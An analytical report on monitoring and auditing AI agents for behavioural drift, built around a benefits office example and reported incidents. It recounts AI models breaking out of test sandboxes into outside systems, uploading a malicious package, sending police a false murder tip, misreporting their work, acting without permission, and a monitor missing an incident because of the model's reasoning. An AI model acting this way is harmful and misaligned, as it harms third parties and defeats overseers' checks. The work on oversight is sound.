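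The office can delete a trace without breaking the hash chain if it puts only a hash of each trace in the chain and keeps the trace itself elsewhere, because the hash remains after the deletion. It should add a long random number to each trace before hashing it, and delete that number along with the trace. Otherwise, someone who knew the rest of an application could recover the applicant's income by trying every possible figure until the hash matched.

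Removing names from a trace doesn't make it anonymous, because a neighbour might recognise a family with triplets and a recent house fire. Auditors should therefore read traces on the office's premises, under a duty of confidence, and take away only counts and findings. This is a reasonable compromise, but some applicants will still lose some privacy so that the office treats all applicants better. The office should tell applicants this when they apply.

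### Trade secrets, cost and who pays the auditor

Companies object that outsiders could leak their methods. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would help malicious actors. Manheim and colleagues reply that financial auditors have long had full access to companies' books and kept them confidential. People who read a company's accounts know that an independent auditor could check the invoices they can't see.

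METR's terms add a useful safeguard by letting the auditor disclose that a company has made redactions and whether the findings depend on them. Readers could then draw a conclusion when an auditor mentions no redactions. The objection is also much weaker at the benefits office. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent has become harsher needs its prompts, traces and probe results, but rarely the provider's weights, and a city has little reason to keep its own instructions secret from its citizens.

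Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A city would need to spend far less. An outside auditor who spent half an hour on each of 400 traces, at $150 an hour, would charge $30,000. If a fault were causing 200 wrongful denials a week, at $2,000 of harm each, the audit would pay for itself by ending the fault half a day sooner. If the chance of such a fault in a given year were only one in ten, the audit would have to end it about five days sooner to break even. The calculation is less favourable for a small charity whose agent answers 50 questions a week, which is a reason to scale legal duties to the number of people affected.

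The objection that auditors won't criticise whoever pays them is harder to answer. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. METR takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this isn't enough. He cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and stresses that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Huo's (2026) NPR report on the field, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises similar doubts.

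METR's record partly answers the worry that a company can dismiss a critical auditor. In May, METR (2026) wrote of a section in Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic didn't end the relationship. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR evaluators access like an employee's, under new terms that don't let it veto what they publish. But Gyges is right that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill, and METR can't know what access it would have lost if its verdict had been harsher.

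There is good evidence from pollution control that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some plants instead had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and checked with repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The same checks would be noisier for AI, because a second opinion on a denial of benefits is less clear-cut than a second measurement of smoke. But random assignment and a central fund would transfer easily. A state could collect a fee from every city that uses an AI agent for benefits, and choose the auditor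 itself.

### Audits that come too late

If a fault begins at a random time, an average of six months will pass before the next annual audit. At 200 wrongful denials a week, the fault would affect 5,200 households in that time. Quarterly audits would reduce the number to about 1,300, which is still far too many if the office relies on auditors to find the fault.

Giving auditors wider and more frequent access helps somewhat. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Evaluators who work inside a company can also watch changes as they happen. Most cities couldn't afford a resident auditor, but they could agree to an extra audit after any material change, such as a new model version or a rewritten prompt.

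Outside auditors should mostly examine the monitoring itself. This also gives a practical answer to the question, raised in NIST's workshops, of how monitoring differs from an audit. The office runs the alarms, the probe set, the AI monitor and the human reviews every week, and once a year an auditor it didn't choose checks whether it ran them honestly. The auditor could recalculate the alarms from the log and ask what the office did about each one, look for baseline changes that nobody signed, draw a fresh random sample that includes dismissed flags, and plant a few known errors in the reviewers' queue without telling the manager. An office that expects this audit has a reason to respond to its alarms throughout the year.

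## Which changes count as ethical drift

Deciding whether a change in an AI system's behaviour is ethical drift requires a standard to compare the behaviour with, and people disagree about what that standard should be. Some would use the system's past behaviour, some a written rule, and others the judgement of the people affected or what happens to those people afterwards.

### One change, four standards

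Suppose 300 of the office's weekly applicants work for cash and have no payslip. The version of the agent that the city approved denied 240 of them. A new model version accepts a signed letter from the employer instead and denies only 90. Total denials fall from 2,500 to 2,350 a week, which is about three and a half standard errors below the baseline and sets off an alarm.

This is drift by the standard of past behaviour. The office can apply that standard the next day, and anyone who wants to keep the change has to explain it. But a baseline includes whatever was already wrong when the office recorded it. If the agent should never have denied most of those 240 people, restoring the old rate would mean wrongly denying people again.

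The office's written rule requires "proof of income". The council members who wrote it had payslips in mind and never decided whether a letter from an employer would do, so the new grants either violate the rule or apply it better, depending on how strictly one reads it. The council could add a line about letters, but the agent would soon meet a case the new wording doesn't cover, such as a street vendor who has no employer.

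Most of the cash workers would welcome the change. But at $600 per grant, the 150 extra grants cost $90,000 a week, and if the council won't raise the budget, other applicants will get less or wait longer. A charity might object too, because employers could demand favours in return for a letter. All these people have a stake in the decision, so the result of any consultation depends on whom the office asks and how it weighs their answers.

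Outcomes could resolve part of the disagreement. If fewer cash workers lose their homes and few of the letters turn out to be false, the change was probably good. But evictions and fraud investigations take months, and the agent will have made 3,900 extra grants after 26 weeks. Rents and wages will also have changed, so the office would need a comparison group, such as cash workers in a nearby city that still requires payslips.

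On the day of the alarm, the change is drift from past behaviour, but most cash workers consider it an improvement. Neither the rule nor the outcomes yet show whether to treat it as drift or as an improvement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

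The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The users' ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

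Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what they call a "vibe check", and some reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it now calls wrong.

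Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite three employees who remember the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone setting up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had a more specific warning than the company's account suggests.

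The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced by early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, from late March, was a poor baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback was a complete success by the standard of past behaviour, but it left the sycophancy from the earlier update in place.

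OpenAI then changed its release process in several ways:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the checks before release.
- Spot checks by experienced staff carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.
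- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

### Numbers against judgement

The testers' judgement was better than the numbers in this case. OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its replies, then tested it by asking users the same thing, so the test could hardly detect a model that had become too eager to be liked. A more independent test was possible, since the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for its models, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

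One correct hunch is also little evidence of how reliable hunches are. OpenAI doesn't report how many updates felt slightly off to testers but turned out to be fine. The best response would have been to find out what felt wrong, write a test for it and hold the update until the results came in. A short delay would have mattered little compared with the risk of releasing a faulty update to the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week.

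Users disagreed about the update. People in the A/B test preferred it and were more likely to come back daily, while ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend.

The worst outcomes took longest to emerge, so an operator who waited for evidence of them before acting would have waited for months. By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Times report doesn't establish that the April update caused any particular case, and Altman had received the first worrying emails from users in March, before the update.

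In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy but wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and sometimes pressed on without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

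The benefits office could face the same trade-off. Suppose a new version of its agent emails the employer for a copy when a payslip is missing, instead of giving up. More families get the help they qualify for, and the office's completion rate improves. But one applicant's boss learns from the email that she needs benefits, which she hadn't told him.

### How steady moral verdicts are

A model's moral verdict can depend on a question's wording, which is why Kaplan worded each of his questions six ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this with 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. An AI model then rewrote the dilemmas without changing the underlying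 conflict. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that the conflict was intact in all of them.

| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model judged the same text three times | 8.3% (at least one of the three verdicts differed) |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view or the forum's usual phrasing | 24.3% |
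| The model had to explain its reasons before its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions and no list of possible verdicts | 55.0% |

In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine made her anxious, then asked whether he was wrong to do so. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him.

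The 55% figure is uncertain because it depends on another AI model sorting free-form advice into verdicts, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time. The tests of prompt format used equal numbers of each kind of verdict. This gave extra weight to dilemmas where nobody or everybody was at fault, which were the least stable, so the rates for an ordinary mix would probably be lower. Trivial edits may also matter more than the average suggests. They changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, but the model gave conflicting verdicts on only 3.9% of dilemmas when it judged the same text three times.

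Newer models may be more consistent, but four models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the prompt-format tests.

The effect of point of view matters to the office for fairness as well as measurement. Retelling a story in the third person changed the verdict 27.3% of the time, and a charity that applies on behalf of homeless people writes in the third person. Two people in the same circumstances could get different decisions because a charity caseworker wrote the letter for one of them.

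### Values across model generations

Other researchers have tried to measure a model's values directly by giving it surveys designed for people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both models and people on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, and calculated each model's distance from the average person. For comparison, the average distance between people was 0.527.

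| Model | Distance from the average person | Three strongest values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |

Successive models in a family had different value profiles, so Zhang and colleagues call the model version essential metadata for any evaluation of values. Answers also varied within a single version. In a separate test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the emoji that best fitted a message. Over five runs, they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions, even at a setting meant to keep randomness low. Having a model reason step by step also changed its value scores.

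*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), a smaller study, asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenarios, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". It compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models judged disloyalty less harshly than people did, and cruelty and unfairness more harshly. For almost every provider, the larger and newer models were further from the human average, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 was closer to the average person than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

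The two studies used different questions and groups of people, and Kirgis calls his results preliminary. They are good evidence that values differ between versions, but not that models are steadily drifting in one direction. A model also isn't worse just because it is further from the average person. A new version whose answers oppose unfairness more strongly than most Americans' do has moved away from public opinion, but many applicants would welcome that change. Both studies also rely on survey answers, and an agent that gives an admirable answer about fairness may still handle a real application badly.

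### How large a change has to be

Suppose, as in the earlier example, the agent denies eight percentage points more of the office's 200 invented applications in June than in March. The new version may only be reacting differently to the way those applications are worded. To find out, the office could write each application in six ways and run all six sets on both versions. Here are two possible results, with the change in the denial rate in percentage points:

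| Wording | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Original letter | +8 | +8 |
| Plain first-person account | +3 | +6 |
| Third-person account from a charity | −2 | +9 |
| One unimportant sentence removed | +6 | +5 |
| One irrelevant detail added | +1 | +7 |
| Shorter letter | −4 | +7 |
| **Average change** | **+2.0** | **+7.0** |
| Standard error of the average | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The standard error is the standard deviation of the six changes, *s*, divided by the square root of the number of wordings, *k*. The office should call the change general drift only if

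|average change| > *t* × *s* / √*k*

Here *t* allows for the small number of wordings, and with six wordings it is 2.57 at the usual 5% significance level. To be significant, the average change must be at least 4.8 points for Result A, where it is only 2.0, and at least 1.5 points for Result B, where it is 7.0. An office that had tested only the original letters would have seen an eight-point rise in both cases and drawn the same conclusion.

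Result A may still call for action. If most applicants write letters like the original ones, the agent is denying more applicants, and the office needs to fix that whatever the cause. The office should choose test wordings that resemble its real mail and check the common ones separately. The test rules out only the broader claim that the new version has become harsher towards people in those circumstances.

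The office's own prompt needs different treatment because every applicant gets the same one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that if staff rewrite the prompt when the model changes, the rewrite alone could change a fifth of the answers.

### When the reviewers change

So far this assumes that the people who judge the agent keep the same standard, which Bate and Lloyd (2026) doubt in *AI can slowly shift an organisation’s core principles*. Generative AI writes the summaries, emails and justifications that organisations use to explain themselves, and a constant supply of fluent reasons can gradually change what people accept as a good reason. They compare this to social media, which made intrusions on privacy feel normal to many younger users.

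The support for this is an argument and examples rather than data, but the mechanism is plausible. A caseworker who reads hundreds of polite, well-organised denial letters a month may come to feel that a missing payslip is reason enough to refuse a family. This differs from deferring to the agent's advice on one case. Having caseworkers decide before seeing the agent's answer protects against deference, but it wouldn't help here, because they would reach the harsher decision on their own.

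The office could detect such a shift by having reviewers judge old cases again without knowing that they are old. In March, it could select 100 denials by a fixed rule, such as every denial where the applicant's income was within 5% of the limit, until it had enough. In December, it would change the names and dates, remove the earlier verdicts and mix the cases into the normal queue, along with the rules that applied in March. It would also select 100 new denials by the same rule. The results might look like this:

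| Cases | When reviewers judged them | Denials judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 30 of 100 |
| March | December | 18 of 100 |
| December | December | 18 of 100 |

By the reviewers' December standard, the agent's decisions are as good as they were in March, but the reviewers have become more lenient towards it. Without the repeated judgements, the office would report that unjustified denials had fallen from 30% to 18% and might conclude that the agent had improved.

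If the reviewers' standard had stayed the same, a split as uneven as 15 verdicts changing from unjustified to justified and three changing the other way would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The office has to repeat all 100 cases, however. If it repeated only the 30 that reviewers had called unjustified, ordinary inconsistency could only reduce the number of unjustified verdicts, which would look like leniency.

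This test can't show that the AI agent caused the shift. Budget pressure or a new manager could also have caused it. Caseworkers in a team that doesn't use the agent could judge the same cases in both months. If only the agent's reviewers changed their verdicts, the agent would be a more likely cause. The December standard might also be better, for example because reviewers have learned that many of those families had savings. The office should ask reviewers to explain the 18 changed verdicts before it decides which standard to keep.

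### Settling the question in practice

The office can use different standards for different purposes. Past behaviour is the best guide to whether something has changed, because the figures are available immediately. A written rule is the best basis for deciding whether the change may stay, because applicants can read it beforehand and cite it in an appeal. The people affected are the most likely to notice what the rule leaves out, and the council can use outcomes to judge whether to rewrite it.

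The office should also decide in advance who will rule on a disputed change, how soon, and what the agent should do meanwhile. For the cash workers, a named official might have two weeks to rule. If a mistaken grant costs $600 and a wrongful denial does $2,000 of harm, the agent should keep accepting employers' letters during that time as long as more than about 23% of the extra grants go to people who qualify (600 divided by 2,600). Caseworkers could estimate that share by investigating 50 of the extra grants.

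Evidence could help resolve some of the dispute. Each time an alarm goes off, the office could record how large the change was, how staff judged it under the written rule, and how a panel of applicants judged it. A year later, it could compare those records with appeals, evictions and confirmed fraud. After 20 or 30 such changes, the office would have some idea whether the panel's objections predicted harm better than the size of the change did.

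No such record could show whether a family paid in cash should get help before a family with a payslip when there isn't enough money for both. In a city, elected councillors should decide that in public, and the office should adjust its baseline to match. The agent's 150 extra grants a week would count as drift from the day the council rejected employers' letters, but if the council accepted them, a return to the agent's old behaviour would be drift.

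## What searches of past traces have found and missed

The benefits office can rule on a change in its agent's behaviour only after somebody notices it. If no alarm has gone off, the office can still search its stored traces, but people disagree about how much it should rely on these searches. Supporters argue that searchers can use an old trace to answer a question nobody had thought of when the agent made the decision. Critics reply that a family may have lost its flat by then, and that searchers find only what they think to look for, in the records they remember they have.

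The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which searched its own traces several times between July and October 2026. It was looking for single serious acts by several models, so its results provide little evidence about gradual drift. But a search for drift would have the same problems of coverage and delay.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day they found signs that Claude had reached it, and stopped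 all such tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by a company called Irregular, was connected to the internet through a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were against the same target.

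At that rate, someone would need to read about 70,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. Anthropic found all six within a day of starting to look, which is a strong argument for targeted searches.

The same episode also supports the critics. The earliest incident dated from April, so its trace had been in storage for about three months by the time of the July search. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In another incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's own security removed it about an hour later, and a search in July could not have undone that. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs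 more thoroughly.

### The traces that the first search left out

On 2 September, Casar, the congressman who had asked for Anthropic's logs, complained that the company still hadn't told him which periods, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in those transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing for METR's review.

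The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model accidentally made its exercise impossible by giving the target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. It then got into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

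The July search didn't include the January run, so a better reviewer wouldn't have caught this case. Searching 141,006 traces sounded thorough, but that count doesn't show how many traces were missing. An operator also can't rely on its own settings to build the inventory of runs. All four incidents happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, so a search limited to runs with permission to go online would have missed all of them.

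Some relevant traces may be held by another organisation. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of its 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI found these runs by examining its own tests.

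The benefits office could easily have similar gaps. Its main database might leave out the pilot that ran before approval, cases a contractor handled during a busy month, and the logs of a second agent that checks documents. Before searching, the office should list every place where the agent has run and compare the number of traces from each with an independent count, such as the provider's bills.

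### A search of 481 million traces

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. The search had two stages:

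1. A first pass looked through all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass had picked out.

The first pass sent on 1.9% of the transcripts (9.2 ÷ 481). The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain many more break-ins of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct, because the second stage didn't cover the remaining 472 million transcripts. A model that falsified its results inside a sealed test environment, for example, would have left no web address to find. The first stage could also have missed a real connection if the tool that made it didn't record the address.

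The second stage can also fail, because the reviewing model may judge a bad transcript acceptable. Anthropic saw this when it tested some new monitors, which look for sabotage and extreme recklessness after a run has ended, on three of the known incidents. The monitors caught two but missed the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The September search did find that incident, but it might have missed a similar one that nobody knew about.

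Finding all four known incidents is also limited evidence of how many such incidents the search would catch. A search that catches only 47% of them would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because Anthropic designed the search after studying those four incidents.

The number of transcripts also limits what a search can report. If Claude had flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had 9,200 to check, many of them very long. An operator with this many traces has to reserve human review for the more serious cases, so people will not see the less serious ones.

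The benefits office has few enough traces for an AI model to read them all, so it could skip the first pass and wouldn't miss cases because they lacked a particular word or address. It would still depend on the model to recognise a bad decision.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed several less severe cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, a model had sent the police a false tip about a murder.

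Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

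According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police say they learned of it on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and said the company had to strengthen its safeguards.

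Anthropic took 72 days to find the fake murder tip that its model had sent to Philadelphia police and another nine to tell them, a total delay of 81 days. Press accounts of the delay differ. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, which could wrongly suggest that the company had known about it all that time.

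Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that the company notified the police on the 7th and met them the next day, which would explain both dates. Either way, a rule requiring companies to report incidents immediately would have cut only about nine days from the 81-day delay, because for most of that time the company didn't know about the incident.

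It is unclear from the public accounts whether the September search had already covered this run. It could have, since the model sent the tip in July and Anthropic published the search results on 9 September. The search covered "many non-cyber evaluations", which may or may not have included this run.

If the run was included, the first pass almost certainly selected it, because visiting web pages was the model's whole task. Claude would then have read it and passed over it, perhaps correctly, because the search was for incidents as severe as the break-ins. If the run wasn't included, the inventory was still incomplete after the search had grown to 481 million transcripts. An operator should find out which explanation applies, because it would need to lower the severity threshold in the first case and improve its list of records in the second.

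Either explanation is plausible given the order in which Anthropic carried out its review. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review began with cybersecurity tests and then moved on to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those where it was allowed to. In those other runs, staff looked first for incidents as severe as the break-ins and only later for milder ones. The review was still going on in October. Rijo also notes that Anthropic's report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate how common such behaviour is.

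### How much the delay matters

The gaps between act and discovery were long in all these cases:

| What the model did | When | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into an outside system (Opus 4.6) | January | August or early September | More than six months |
| Earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Sent the false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

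After a single irreversible act, such as posting the letter to the violent partner, a search can only help the operator warn the people affected and prevent a repeat.

Many of the harms in ethical drift recur, so a late search of past traces is still very useful, though an earlier one would be better. Suppose a new model version causes an agent to wrongly deny 200 requests a week. If the office finds the fault after 72 days, the agent has already wrongly denied about 2,060 requests. The office can still prevent the next 200 and reopen the past cases, and the traces contain the names of the people it should write to.

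Much of the delay was avoidable, because the traces existed but nobody had searched them for the problem. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic monitored its tests at the time, but not an argument against storing traces. The office could have an AI model read each day's traces overnight and save the larger searches for questions that come up later.

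Searching sooner helps only if someone acts on the findings. Casar also notes in the letter that, by OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw in late May that its models were communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face nearly two months later.

### Looking for the last incident again

Anthropic widened its searches gradually. In July it looked for escapes like the one OpenAI had just reported, and in September it searched far more transcripts for incidents like those it had found in July. The false tip was a different kind of problem because the harm came from what the model wrote. The model was allowed to be online and didn't break into anything.

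Starting with the most severe cases was sensible because organisations whose passwords had been stolen needed to know quickly. But people may later misread "no other cases of similar or worse severity" as "no other cases".

The office could make the same mistake. Suppose it hears that another city's agent has been sending applicants' diagnoses to their landlords. It searches every letter to a landlord, finds two that mention a diagnosis, and reports that it has dealt with the problem, but it misses five letters to employers that also mention diagnoses. A better search would look for any message that gives an applicant's private details to anyone else. The office should also read some traces chosen at random or because they look unlike those from the approval period, since even a broad description of the last incident may not fit the next one.

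New safeguards can have the same weakness. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that, in testing, blocked all the cases in its October report. That test is necessary, but the builders already knew about those cases. Anthropic seems to recognise this, as it has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

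### Why old traces are still worth keeping

The best reply to the critics is that without stored traces, Anthropic would probably never have found the four break-ins or the false tip. Two of the organisations it contacted in July hadn't noticed the intrusions, and the tip to the police was anonymous and had gone to their spam folder. People outside a company sometimes notice a problem, but the company can't count on that. Rijo mentions one case in which the operator of a link-shortening service contacted Anthropic because Claude had used the service to get around limits on one of its tools.

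The January incident also shows why it helps to keep traces for a long time. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum period for logs in the EU's AI Act, the January transcript would have been gone by the time staff found the overlooked set in August.

Old traces can also be used to test monitors and models. Anthropic ran several kinds of monitor over the July incidents to see which would have caught them. It also restarted models partway through a transcript and changed the evidence they saw to find out whether they would act differently. Neither test would have been possible with only a weekly count of incidents.

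Searching past traces depends on the traces being intact. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, is mildly encouraging. In five of the cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but in none did it effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. This supports searching old traces for now, but it can't show that no agent has ever erased the evidence, because such a case would be unlikely to get into the catalogue.

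### Measuring what a search misses

Anthropic's first pass set aside 472 million traces, too many for a random sample to rule out a large number of bad ones. Even if 3,000 sampled traces were all clean, 472,000 of the rejected traces could still be bad.

Planting known cases would reveal much more. At the benefits office, someone outside the search team could create 100 bad traces, such as letters that disclose a diagnosis or denials that break a rule, with the final step blocked. The traces should vary in severity, and some should be unlike anything the office has seen. They have to enter the records by the same routes as real cases, including the contractor's system and the second agent's logs. If someone copied them straight into the main database, the test couldn't show that the search team had forgotten to look in the other places.

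The results might look like this:

| Stage of the search | Planted cases remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cases planted | 100 | |
| Staff include the trace in the search | 80 | 20 |
| The first pass picks it out | 72 | 8 |
| The AI model flags it | 65 | 7 |
| A person confirms the problem | 62 | 3 |

The search has a recall of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 71%. The table's breakdown is more useful because it shows where to improve the search. A complete inventory could let it find up to 20 more cases, while a perfect AI model would add at most seven. Without the breakdown, the office might have paid for a better model and left the inventory incomplete.

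Planted cases may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so as a further check the office could search for the same problem in a second, independent way and compare the results. Suppose the trace search finds 30 letters that went to the wrong person, and a check of the printing company's address records finds 20, of which 15 are on both lists. The trace search found 15 of the 20 letters that the address check found, or 75%. If it found the same share of all such letters, there are about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so both searches missed about five.

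This works only if the two methods don't tend to miss the same cases. Anthropic designed its September search with the results of its earlier searches in mind, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. Network logs, which record connections separately from what the model writes, would be a better second source. Casar asked Anthropic whether it had collected such logs from its tests and who was responsible for reviewing them.

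Measuring the search's recall would also show how reassuring the September result is. If the search catches 80% of serious incidents, finding four suggests a total of about five, so it probably missed one. If it catches only 20%, finding four suggests a total of about 20, with 16 still undetected in the records.

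## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it acted

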